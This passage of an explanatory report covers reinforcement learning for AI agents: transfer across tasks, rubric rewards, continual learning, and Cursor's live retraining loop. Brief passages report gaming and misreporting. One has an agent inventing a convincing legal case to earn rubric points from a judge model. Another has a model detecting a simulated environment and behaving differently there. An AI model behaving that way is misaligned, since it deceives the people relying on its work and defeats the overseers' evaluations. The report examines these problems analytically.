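The evidence on variety is more limited. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared training in one *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, with training in three. Agents trained with worked examples and RL in a harness called ZeroClaw improved by 13.5 points there, and by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses they had never used. Training in all three produced far larger gains in those two, but these gains don't show transfer because the agents had now trained in both. Better evidence for variety is that the score in ZeroClaw was also slightly higher after training in all three, at 48.5% compared with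 46.0% after training in ZeroClaw alone.

In robotics and other physical control, *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that one agent trained on hundreds of simulated tasks could adapt rapidly to new ones, though it started from demonstrations and still needed some further practice. None of these experiments is close to the scale Barnett and colleagues envision, so they can't refute the prediction, but they do show that training in a handful of environments produces skills mostly confined to those environments.

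### Where the gains arise within a task

You can't tell from an agent's final score which part of a long task it has become better at. A bad early choice can leave it in a situation that even an excellent agent couldn't recover from. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, September 2026) separated early performance from later performance by having one model start a task and another finish it.

They compared two versions of a 7-billion-weight model on ALFWorld, one trained on demonstrations and one trained with RL. The first model acted until the task was exactly two actions from completion, which the simulator could verify. Liu and Qian then copied that situation, including the history, and gave each version two actions to finish. Overall success is the share of attempts that reach such a point multiplied by the share finished from there. In rooms that neither version had seen in training, the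 results were:

| Model that starts | Success if the demonstration-trained model finishes | Success if the RL model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-trained | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| RL | 48.3% | 79.2% |

The RL model was better at both starting and finishing. It came within two actions of success in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 13.3% for the demonstration-trained model. From identical situations, it finished 95.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the other model. Replacing only the starter added more than 42 points to the demonstration-trained model's score. Replacing only the finisher added less than 7, because that model seldom got near enough to the end for a better finisher to help.

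When the demonstration-trained model failed to get within two actions of success, it was almost always stuck in a loop, repeating actions that changed nothing. Allowing it more actions wouldn't have helped much, since the RL model got that close more often with 8 actions than the demonstration-trained model did with 48. This fits the idea that RL can greatly improve performance on long tasks by making familiar steps more reliable, though Liu and Qian did not test whether the demonstration-trained model would have succeeded given hundreds of attempts.

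The pattern was less one-sided in a travel-planning test. With the smallest models, a better finisher alone helped more than a better starter, but with the largest models, the better starter helped more. All the models came from the Qwen family and had at most 7 billion weights.

An agent may learn to stop repeating itself in household tasks without learning to do so in general. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that had trained with RL on ALFWorld and then had to answer questions by searching. It sent nearly the same search again and again and got the same results. This was a single illustrative case with a different trained model.

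### Unfamiliar programming languages

A programmer who understands sorting can sort a list in a new language after reading the manual. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tested whether language models can do the same in two simple but very strange languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a strip of memory, and a Befunge program can run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. The prompts contained the full rules and worked examples.

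The six models averaged 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge on tasks that are easy in Python. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive RL for reasoning, did best in Brainfuck, where it printed two-letter words correctly 65.5% of the time. But even with ten examples, it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. It had no such advantage in Befunge, where none of the models produced working programs for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

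Han and colleagues suspect that predicting text ties a model's reasoning to the particular wording it learned from, and that later RL can't fully undo this. They propose *reward-based pretraining*, in which a model would learn to reason through RL before learning from human text. Because random attempts in a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would almost never earn a reward, the model would start with artificial tasks that use few symbols and move gradually toward natural language. The reasoning network would process only a short stretch of text at a time and fetch facts from a separate memory.

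Han and colleagues' main evidence comes from Go on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained with RL from scratch won every game against one that had only imitated the top 100 players. Against agents that had imitated those players and then trained with RL, it won 66% or 92% of games, depending on how strongly a penalty kept the opponent close to its original play. This shows that staying close to human examples can hold an agent back, but not that learning from them does lasting harm. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty and with unlimited training, both agents could end up playing equally well. They think language models need such a penalty to keep them from drifting into gibberish that scores well. They have not trained a language model from scratch in the way they propose.

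Newer models at first seemed to have the same weakness. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 problems in each of five unfamiliar programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model exceeded 11.2% in any of the five languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running the code.

The same researchers and a colleague then gave models a full working environment in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). Agents could edit files, run code without limit and build on earlier work across four of the languages, with up to three submissions per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

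The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language themselves. After a handwritten Brainfuck program failed, Opus 4.6 wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed. Nobody had suggested this method. When Sharma and colleagues banned it, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Weaker models gained almost nothing from a written description of the strategy, but Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 problems to 64 when given working Python tools.

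An agent that translates a new problem into a familiar language, as good engineers do, shows real transfer. The models that did this started with text prediction, so this kind of transfer does not require reward-based pretraining. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did something similar in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented a compact notation for its notes and built its own tools.

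These results weaken Patel's claim that models can't pick up a new skill by themselves, at least within one session. But a game or a code interpreter responds immediately and consistently, as often as the agent queries it. An agent working on the biologist's macrophages has no such source of feedback, only an expert who can answer a few questions a day.

### Proofs, forecasts and a simulated robot

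In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. No earlier proof existed for them to copy. Mathematics is also about as checkable as work can be. Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, can confirm a proof without anyone's opinion, although people still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. OpenAI had a Lean version a day after finding the proof. The result shows that models can go beyond known mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about fields without an exact checker, because RL has had the most practice in mathematics that has one.

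Forecasting covers a much wider range of subjects. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison, described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

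Events eventually settle each forecast, so nobody has to judge how convincing it sounded. The check is slow and noisy, though. One outcome can't show whether 70% or 90% was the better estimate, and it takes many questions to tell skill from luck. A good forecast is also only part of a job. An adviser who correctly gives a merger a 30% chance still has to decide what the client should do.

Robots are a harder test of breadth, because a text-trained model has little experience of moving a body. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The simulated tasks are easy to check and practise because a simulator, unlike a real kitchen, can measure where each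 object ended up and start again at once.

How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. In the second case, the language model does the planning, while much of the physical skill comes from separate training.

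### Why success does not measure RL alone

The robot is a clear example of a wider attribution problem. A leading AI system combines pretraining, RL, a search through many possible solutions, and tools. When it succeeds at something new, any of these may explain the success.

The two programming studies show that tools can have a large effect. Averaged over the four languages both studies tested, GPT-5.4 solved about 5% of problems with simple feedback and 99.7% in the full working environment, without further training. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose only from 0.3% to 11.3%. The tools were essential, but how much they helped depended on the model's ability to use them. GPT-5.4's ability may come from agentic RL, from the vast amount of Python in its pretraining data, or from both, and the studies can't determine which.

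Comparing successive products narrows the question a little. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, says OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. That would explain why pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of longer reasoning, other late training and tools.

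This matters for predicting progress, though not much for a company deciding whether to buy such a system, because the company gets the whole combination. If agentic RL taught GPT-5.4 how to approach any unfamiliar tool, more of this training should keep extending what models can do. If RL worked mainly because it had a familiar language and an exact checker, the gains could be much smaller in work that offers neither.

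### Rewards for work without an automatic check

No program can test whether legal advice is sound. Developers who want to apply RL to such work often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and have another language model judge the work against it. For an agent's memo on whether a tenant may withhold rent, the rubric might give 4 points for finding the right law, 3 for applying it to the lease, 2 for pointing out missing evidence and 1 for clarity. A memo that meets every criterion except the second scores 7 out of 10, for a reward of 0.7.

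A rubric gives partial credit, so a fairly good attempt can score higher than a hopeless one even when a senior lawyer would sign neither. That difference in scores still gives GRPO a training signal.

The judge can be wrong, however, and training gives the agent many chances to discover its mistakes. If the judge doesn't look up cases, an invented case that sounds convincing may earn the 4 points for finding the right law. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking a grader for it takes "many many iterations". Even exact tests miss things that matter. One researcher observed that many programs can pass the same unit tests, while some are better designed than others.

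A rubric also rewards work that matches its author's idea of good work, which is the prejudgement Silver and Sutton want to avoid. But a grounded reward, based on what happened to the tenant, might take a year to arrive and would depend on the judge in court, the landlord and the quality of the evidence as well as the memo.

Combining several qualities into one score creates another difficulty. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra on long office assignments, the model scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rubrics and on quality of analysis, but lower on presentation. A consultant's client might care about both analysis and presentation. If a developer trained on a combined score, the weight given to each would determine which one the next model learned to do better.

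## Learning that continues after release

GPT-5.4's weights did not change when it worked out how to write programs in unfamiliar languages. Sutton considers this a basic defect. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports his view that language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence, and that a truly intelligent agent has to learn while people are using it.

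### Why a fixed model might fall short

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested to Sutton that workers become useful by learning on the job. Sutton agreed, and said the world is too big for anyone to have taught them everything beforehand. Training on text can teach a model what people usually like, but an assistant needs to know what its particular manager likes. Sutton said that in a continual learner, such knowledge "just goes into the weights".

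He also denied that language models learn from surprise. A model can predict a user's reply if asked, but its weights don't change when the prediction is wrong. Patel pointed out that a model will abandon a failing approach to a maths problem and try another. Much of their disagreement is about whether such a change, which lasts only as long as the conversation, counts as learning.

Sutton's argument rests on the *big world hypothesis*, which Javed presented at Amii, a Canadian AI institute. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. A courier, for instance, can't know every street and parking rule in the country, so it makes more sense to learn the current district in detail and forget the details of the last one. Kumar,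 Lewandowski and colleagues say in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that such an agent must take in, keep and discard the right information.

A larger network would not remove the limit. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a program running inside a larger computer that also runs its world. They prove that such an agent of any capacity is equivalent to one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

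So a limited agent will usually have something left to learn, but this doesn't show how much worse it performs if it stops learning. A fixed model could never reach the best possible policy and still do a job better than any person. The hypothesis supports Sutton's conclusion about general intelligence only if stopping makes performance much worse.

### A definition of continual reinforcement learning

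*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) counts a problem as continual RL "if the best agents never stop learning". The definition starts with a *basis*, a set of policies for the agent to search through, such as every possible setting of a network's weights. A *learning rule* uses everything that has happened so far to select the policy in the basis that acts next. An agent has stopped learning once it behaves like a single policy in the basis forever after, and a continual learner never reaches that point.

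One of their examples is a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the version changes, and the agent isn't told. No single policy in the basis is best for long. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each position and revises it after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (new result − old estimate).

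The step size, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Abel and colleagues compared an agent that kept α at 0.1 with one that gradually reduced it to zero, which is the usual way to make learning settle. At 0.1, an outdated estimate loses about 90% of its influence after 22 updates. Once α has shrunk to 0.0001, this takes about 23,000 updates, and the world has probably changed many times by then. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

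Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis, the set of policies it is compared with. For example, a network with fixed weights could remember its recent rewards and so recognise which of the ten worlds it is in. It is a continual learner if the basis contains simple policies that look only at the agent's current position, because it keeps switching between them, but not if the basis contains the possible settings of its own weights, because its setting never changes. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and reply that practical limits on memory and computing power leave designers with only a few sensible choices of basis.

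The definition therefore doesn't settle the dispute over language models. A model with fixed weights and a good memory can go on adapting, so a designer could reasonably say that it learns continually or that it doesn't. The definition also leaves open which real tasks are continual. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a fixed optimal policy would end learning, so the environments of interest must not have one. Checkers has one, since researchers have solved the game, and a program that has learned it gains nothing by learning further.

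### Four sources of change after release

Behdin and colleagues argue that most real deployments are unlike checkers. Their argument covers what they call *measurable deployment*, in which an agent is too limited to find the best policy but still receives a reward signal after release. They identify four ways in which such an agent's situation changes:

| Source of change | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like |
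| The environment | Hardware ages, seasons turn and markets shift |
| The goal | A company changes its priorities, or a regulator adds a safety limit |
| Novelty | The agent meets situations missing from its training, including rare disasters that it has treated as impossible |

A fixed policy gets worse as these changes build up. When its performance falls below a level set by human experts, the developer retrains it, and the decline begins again. Behdin and colleagues plot this cycle as a sawtooth and contrast it with a continual learner whose performance stays high throughout. Their chart is an illustration rather than a plot of measurements, so it doesn't show how far any real product's performance falls before retraining.

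They accept that periodic retraining counts as a learning rule under the formal definition. But they object that people outside the system usually decide when and how to retrain it, which limits the agent to what those people know. They want the agent to decide for itself, and think this matters most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no upper limit, as in trading shares. They cite the code-completion tool Cursor Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft as evidence that learning from live use is already worthwhile.

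This argument is about performance and leaves out the fact that people deciding whether to retrain a system can also ask whether it should change at all. It also depends on a reward that people can trust. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner gets only sporadic feedback in a home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what an agent learns. Their conclusion therefore doesn't extend to work such as legal advice unless someone finds a reliable way to score it.

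### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rod, hinged at one end, that an agent must swing upright and hold there. The reward is negative at every step and gets closer to zero as the rod becomes more upright and steady. In their version, the Rusting Pendulum, friction in the hinge grows roughly with the square of time, so an old policy eventually pushes too weakly to raise the rod. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran it without further learning.

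The later copies did as well as the learner with an ordinary hinge, because the best policy never changed. As friction rose in the rusting hinge, the copies got worse, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. This trend appeared across 30 runs.

However, the conditions favoured the learner. It received an exact reward at every step, and the agent could observe the rod's position and speed but not the friction. A fixed policy trained with many levels of friction, and given a memory of how the rod responded to its last few pushes, might also have coped. Robotics researchers vary their simulations for this reason, though Behdin and colleagues doubt that any finite training phase can cover everything that will change.

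The learner also used a simple linear method with fixed features. Language models are deep networks, which are much harder to keep training.

### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

A deep network that keeps learning can fail in two ways. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills. Many skills share the same weights, so training a model on a new tax code may make it worse at French. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline in the ability to learn anything new, and it can happen even when the old skills no longer matter. Developers commonly avoid both problems by discarding the old network and training a new one from scratch on the old and new data. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

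Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They paired 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, to make a long series of tasks. A network might first have to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each task, it went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then labelled 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder over time, so falling scores would mean the network was losing its ability to learn.

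On early tasks, the networks labelled up to 88% of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a far simpler model, and some did worse.

Another experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation. A network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still practising on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

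The RL results were more dramatic. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with the RL algorithm PPO. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. An RL agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so the data can keep changing even when the environment doesn't.

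Inside the failing networks, many of the units, or artificial neurons, had become dormant or had come to resemble one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces the units that contribute least. After each update, the algorithm revises a usefulness score, *u*, for every unit:

new *u* = 0.99 × old *u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × (sum of |*w*|).

Here *h* is the unit's output and each *w* is a weight that connects it to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is small or the weights leaving it are small. From time to time, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then leaves the unit in place until it has had time to become useful. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the last layer had 512 units and the algorithm replaced about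 one of them every 200 updates.

That eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot walking. The penalty, a standard technique called L2 regularisation, worked well by itself on the ImageNet tasks, with networks still improving after 5,000 tasks.

The networks were tiny compared with today's language models, and Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large models would have cost too much. In another test, on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some. So it is uncertain how serious the problem would be in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

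Sutton has since gone further, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation in the interview with Sequoia Capital. Replacing only the least-used units should limit the damage to old skills, but the main experiments didn't test this. On ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues scored each network only on its current task, and in the test with 100 kinds of object, the network kept training on the old ones.

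### Sutton's OaK design

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's plan for an agent that learns everything through use. An *option* is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until you reach the door. *Knowledge* is what the agent expects to happen if it follows an option to the end. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps that the agent repeats. For a robot playing with a rattle, they might go like this:

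1. The robot constructs a feature that detects the rattling sound.
2. It sets itself the subtask of producing the sound again.
3. It learns an option that does so, which is to shake the toy until it rattles.
4. It learns a model of that option, including how long the shaking takes and what else happens.
5. It uses the model in planning, for example to get the attention of someone across the room.

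*重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Sutton suggested making an agent's own learning progress a kind of internal reward. He illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next. With such a reward, the agent would leave a toy once it had nothing more to learn from it, as a bored baby does.

OaK also partly addresses Ord's objection that a reward carries too little information, because, as Sutton told Patel, an agent can learn its model of the world from everything it senses.

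Every weight in OaK would have its own step size, which the agent would adjust as it learned. In principle, the agent could use large steps for a client's changing preferences and tiny ones for arithmetic, so it could learn the preferences without overwriting the arithmetic.

Most of this is still a plan. Sutton told the MIT audience that OaK needs reliable continual learning, that "we don't have it yet", and that its absence is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples. The first of the five steps, generating new features from existing ones, is also an unsolved problem, according to The Tech.

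According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, a start-up run by the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab in July 2026. They aim to build a learner with a trillion weights that runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Later that month, Sutton told reporters he was still raising money. No OaK system exists yet to compare with the leading language models.

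### Long contexts, written memory and retraining

Many people who work on language models think most of the benefit of continual learning is possible without changing a model's weights during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever consider the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees. The AI newsletter Interconnects calls what Patel wants "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", meaning that a model mostly needs better access to the right information.

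A very long context is one way to let a model keep learning after release. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. If an office worker reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, 500 days of work come to 15 million tokens. At that rate of growth, context lengths would go from 1 million tokens to more than 15 million within a year. Epoch AI cautions that such long contexts will be too slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

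Written memory takes less compute because the model saves short notes and reads only those it needs. *When Memories Get Good* reports that early models using this method overemphasized notes that were irrelevant to the task. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up one irrelevant note that Anthropic's Claude ignored. The essay predicts that this ordinary kind of continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. One test note is weak evidence, but the experiments with unfamiliar programming languages also support this prediction, since the strongest agents adapted without changes to their weights.

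*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the deeper objection that a network with fixed weights would have to imitate internally the effect of weight changes that a learning algorithm may make over millions of steps. A commenter replied that the model doesn't have to do all of this internally, since it can write itself notes, for example about where to look first the next time it meets a similar bug.

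That reply works for knowledge that can be put into words. A note can record that a client wants prices in euros, but nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from a note. Recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides probably falls between these cases. A long context could hold hundreds of labelled examples, which might be enough, but the model would have to use them again for every slide. A collection of notes also grows, so the agent still has to choose what to keep, as the big world hypothesis predicts.

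Periodic retraining can move lasting knowledge into a model's weights. The leading models improved greatly between mid-2025 and mid-2026 through new releases, without learning continually in Sutton's sense. But benchmark scores measure breadth, and a new general release lacks knowledge of how a particular office works unless the developer has trained it on that office's data.

Together, these methods cast doubt on the idea that a model with fixed weights can't do most jobs. They haven't yet been shown to let such a model improve at one job for a year the way a person does. Written memory is also easier to oversee, because a person can read the notes and delete a bad one, whereas nobody can reliably find and remove one lesson from a network's weights.

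### Updating a language model's weights during use

Researchers are also trying to connect the two kinds of memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and argues that recent research may let models keep learning in their weights sooner than most people assume.

NVIDIA describes one such method, TTT-E2E, which trains a model on the text in its context while the model is in use. The text provides the correct answers, as in pretraining, so no reward is necessary. In tests on models with 3 billion weights, researchers found no context length at which the method stopped working. This shows that updating a language model's weights during use can be helpful. But the method is a way to handle long documents efficiently, and the tests don't show that a model can keep learning from its successes and mistakes for months.

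Learning in context may also make weight updates safer. In a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that if a model can tell from its context which task it is doing, it can confine an update to the weights that matter for that task. Chan also warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single base model that doesn't change.

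Learning in the weights would let many copies of an agent learn in different places and pool the results, which people can't do. Sutton told Patel that this would be very powerful but that corruption would become a big concern. An agent that absorbed what another had learned about a new game or Indonesia might also take in something like a computer virus, or change so much that it effectively destroyed itself.

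## How an automated deployment loop works, stage by stage

Even without a model that learns from every conversation, a company can retrain an ordinary one so often that users encounter several versions in a day. The coding company Cursor has done this with its model Composer, using a method it calls real-time RL, which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. SpaceX has since renamed the Cursor product Grok Build, as Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

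### Before the model reaches users

Real-time RL improves a model that already works. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, by training it further on code and then applying RL in simulated coding sessions. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the simulated stage has to come first because people won't use a bad model, and without users Cursor gets no feedback to train on.

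A simulated session can reproduce the programmer's computer well, running real commands on a real project, but it reproduces the programmer badly because someone has to guess what a user would say about the result. Cassano adds that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently. Training on real sessions avoids both problems, but it means Cursor experiments on its customers.

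### One cycle of Composer

Each cycle starts when software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Data pipelines then carry billions of tokens from these sessions to the training system. This stage has to be automatic, since a person reading at normal speed without a break would need more than five years to read one billion tokens. People decide what the software records and what the pipeline discards. Cursor doesn't publish the full rules, or how many users contribute to a cycle.

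Another program turns users' responses into rewards. Cassano describes these responses as signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. If a programmer asks for a corrected date format, keeps the edit and moves on to another file, that would presumably count in the model's favour, while a reply that the edit broke the tests would count against it. Nobody has to read the exchange or ask the programmer for a rating.

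People choose these signals and set their weights, but Cursor doesn't disclose the formula. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives more detail on the simulated stage, where the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It doesn't disclose how many of these rewards and penalties are also used in the live loop.

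Training software then calculates how to change the weights. Staff choose the algorithm and its settings, but they can't simply reuse GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. In the Sequoia interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, says a simulation can make 16 or 128 attempts at a task, while a real request produces only one. If a user complains about that attempt, the model may have done badly or the task may have been nearly impossible. Averaging over many requests reduces this random error slowly, since cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many requests. Jackson and colleagues confirm that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, but they don't say how large.

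The new checkpoint then goes through automated tests for any significant loss of ability. One of these is CursorBench, which Cursor's staff build from their own engineers' coding sessions. In one task, a programmer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to find the fault using the code and logs that also contain irrelevant warnings. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Staff regularly replace the tasks with harder ones.

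If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins with data from its users. The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor doesn't disclose how large a drop in a test score would stop a release, or whether a person approves each one.

Human judgement is easiest to see in monitoring. During simulated RL, staff noticed that Composer had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal instead of its other tools. They add rewards when they find habits like these. Monitoring has also led them to change the reward in the live loop.

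### Why on-policy data leads to short cycles

The policy gradient requires on-policy data, meaning answers from the current model, so each update makes the recorded answers out of date. In a simulation, the new version can produce fresh answers immediately, and a training step for Composer 2 took 5 to 15 minutes. Real programmers respond only to the version they are using, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect on-policy data for the next update.

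Release is therefore part of training. A five-hour cycle with one large update per cycle allows about 34 updates a week, while a company releasing a new version monthly would make 12 a year.

Cursor could update the model several times on the same data, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this off-policy training makes the model more likely to take a behaviour too far. For example, if users prefer shorter explanations, one update might shorten them by a fifth. A second update on the same data would shorten them again before any user had responded to the first change.

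Behdin and colleagues note that the need for fresh data comes from the policy gradient method, not the problem it is solving. Programmers' habits and software libraries change little in five hours. An algorithm that learned well from older data could keep up with those changes on a slower schedule, leaving more time for testing.

Longer tasks also create pressure for longer cycles. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works overnight won't get its reward until morning. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work. Cassano says that Cursor is shortening the cycle for now, while it looks for stable settings, but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer. Live training also leaves expensive chips idle while Cursor waits for users to produce the data.

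### Results for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report results from A/B testing, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. With the improved Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response.

Improvements of this size can be valuable in a widely used product, but these figures are hard to assess. Cursor doesn't disclose the number of users in the test, its length, the margin of error, or how many training cycles produced the gains. The measures of edits and follow-ups also resemble the user signals that Cursor trains on. If they are part of the reward, the results show that training improved the measures it targeted. That is weaker evidence that programmers got better code, since an edit may stay in a project only because nobody has checked it.

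### Cursor Tab

Cursor had first used the method on Tab, a much smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather users' responses for the next update, so Tab receives up to about 33 million requests per cycle.

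Tab's reward is simpler than Composer's because the programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Staff set that threshold by choosing the rewards. If they changed the rewards to 0.9 and −0.1, the threshold would fall to 10% and users would see more suggestions they didn't want. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

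A company could instead use a separate filter. GitHub's Copilot, a competing tool, reportedly had one in 2022 that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Engineers can read and change such a threshold directly. Tab's threshold is implicit in its weights, so changing it requires more training.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. Behdin and colleagues cite this result, among others, in favour of continual learning. However, Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor, not with a copy of the new model that had stopped learning, so the result shows that training on users' choices can help, but not that the training has to continue.

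### Driver matching at Lyft

The ride-hailing company Lyft went further and let its ride-matching algorithm learn while making decisions, with no separate release for each update. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, call it the first documented algorithm of its kind to learn in real time (*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, 2023).

Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and looks for the set of matches with the highest total value. The nearest driver isn't always the best choice, because the trip's destination may be better or worse for finding the next fare. Lyft therefore uses a value function to estimate how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on. For example, if one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the average is $225.

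The value of a trip is its fare plus the value of the destination, minus the value of the driver's present location, ignoring cancellations and the discount for later earnings. If the present location is worth $30, a $20 trip to a suburb worth $15 has a value of $5. A $12 trip to an airport worth $40 has a value of $22, so it is the better trip despite its lower fare. The algorithm keeps revising its estimates of location values as drivers complete trips or wait without passengers. When demand rose and drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the estimates climbed above the previous week's and then fell, without anyone having to retrain the system.

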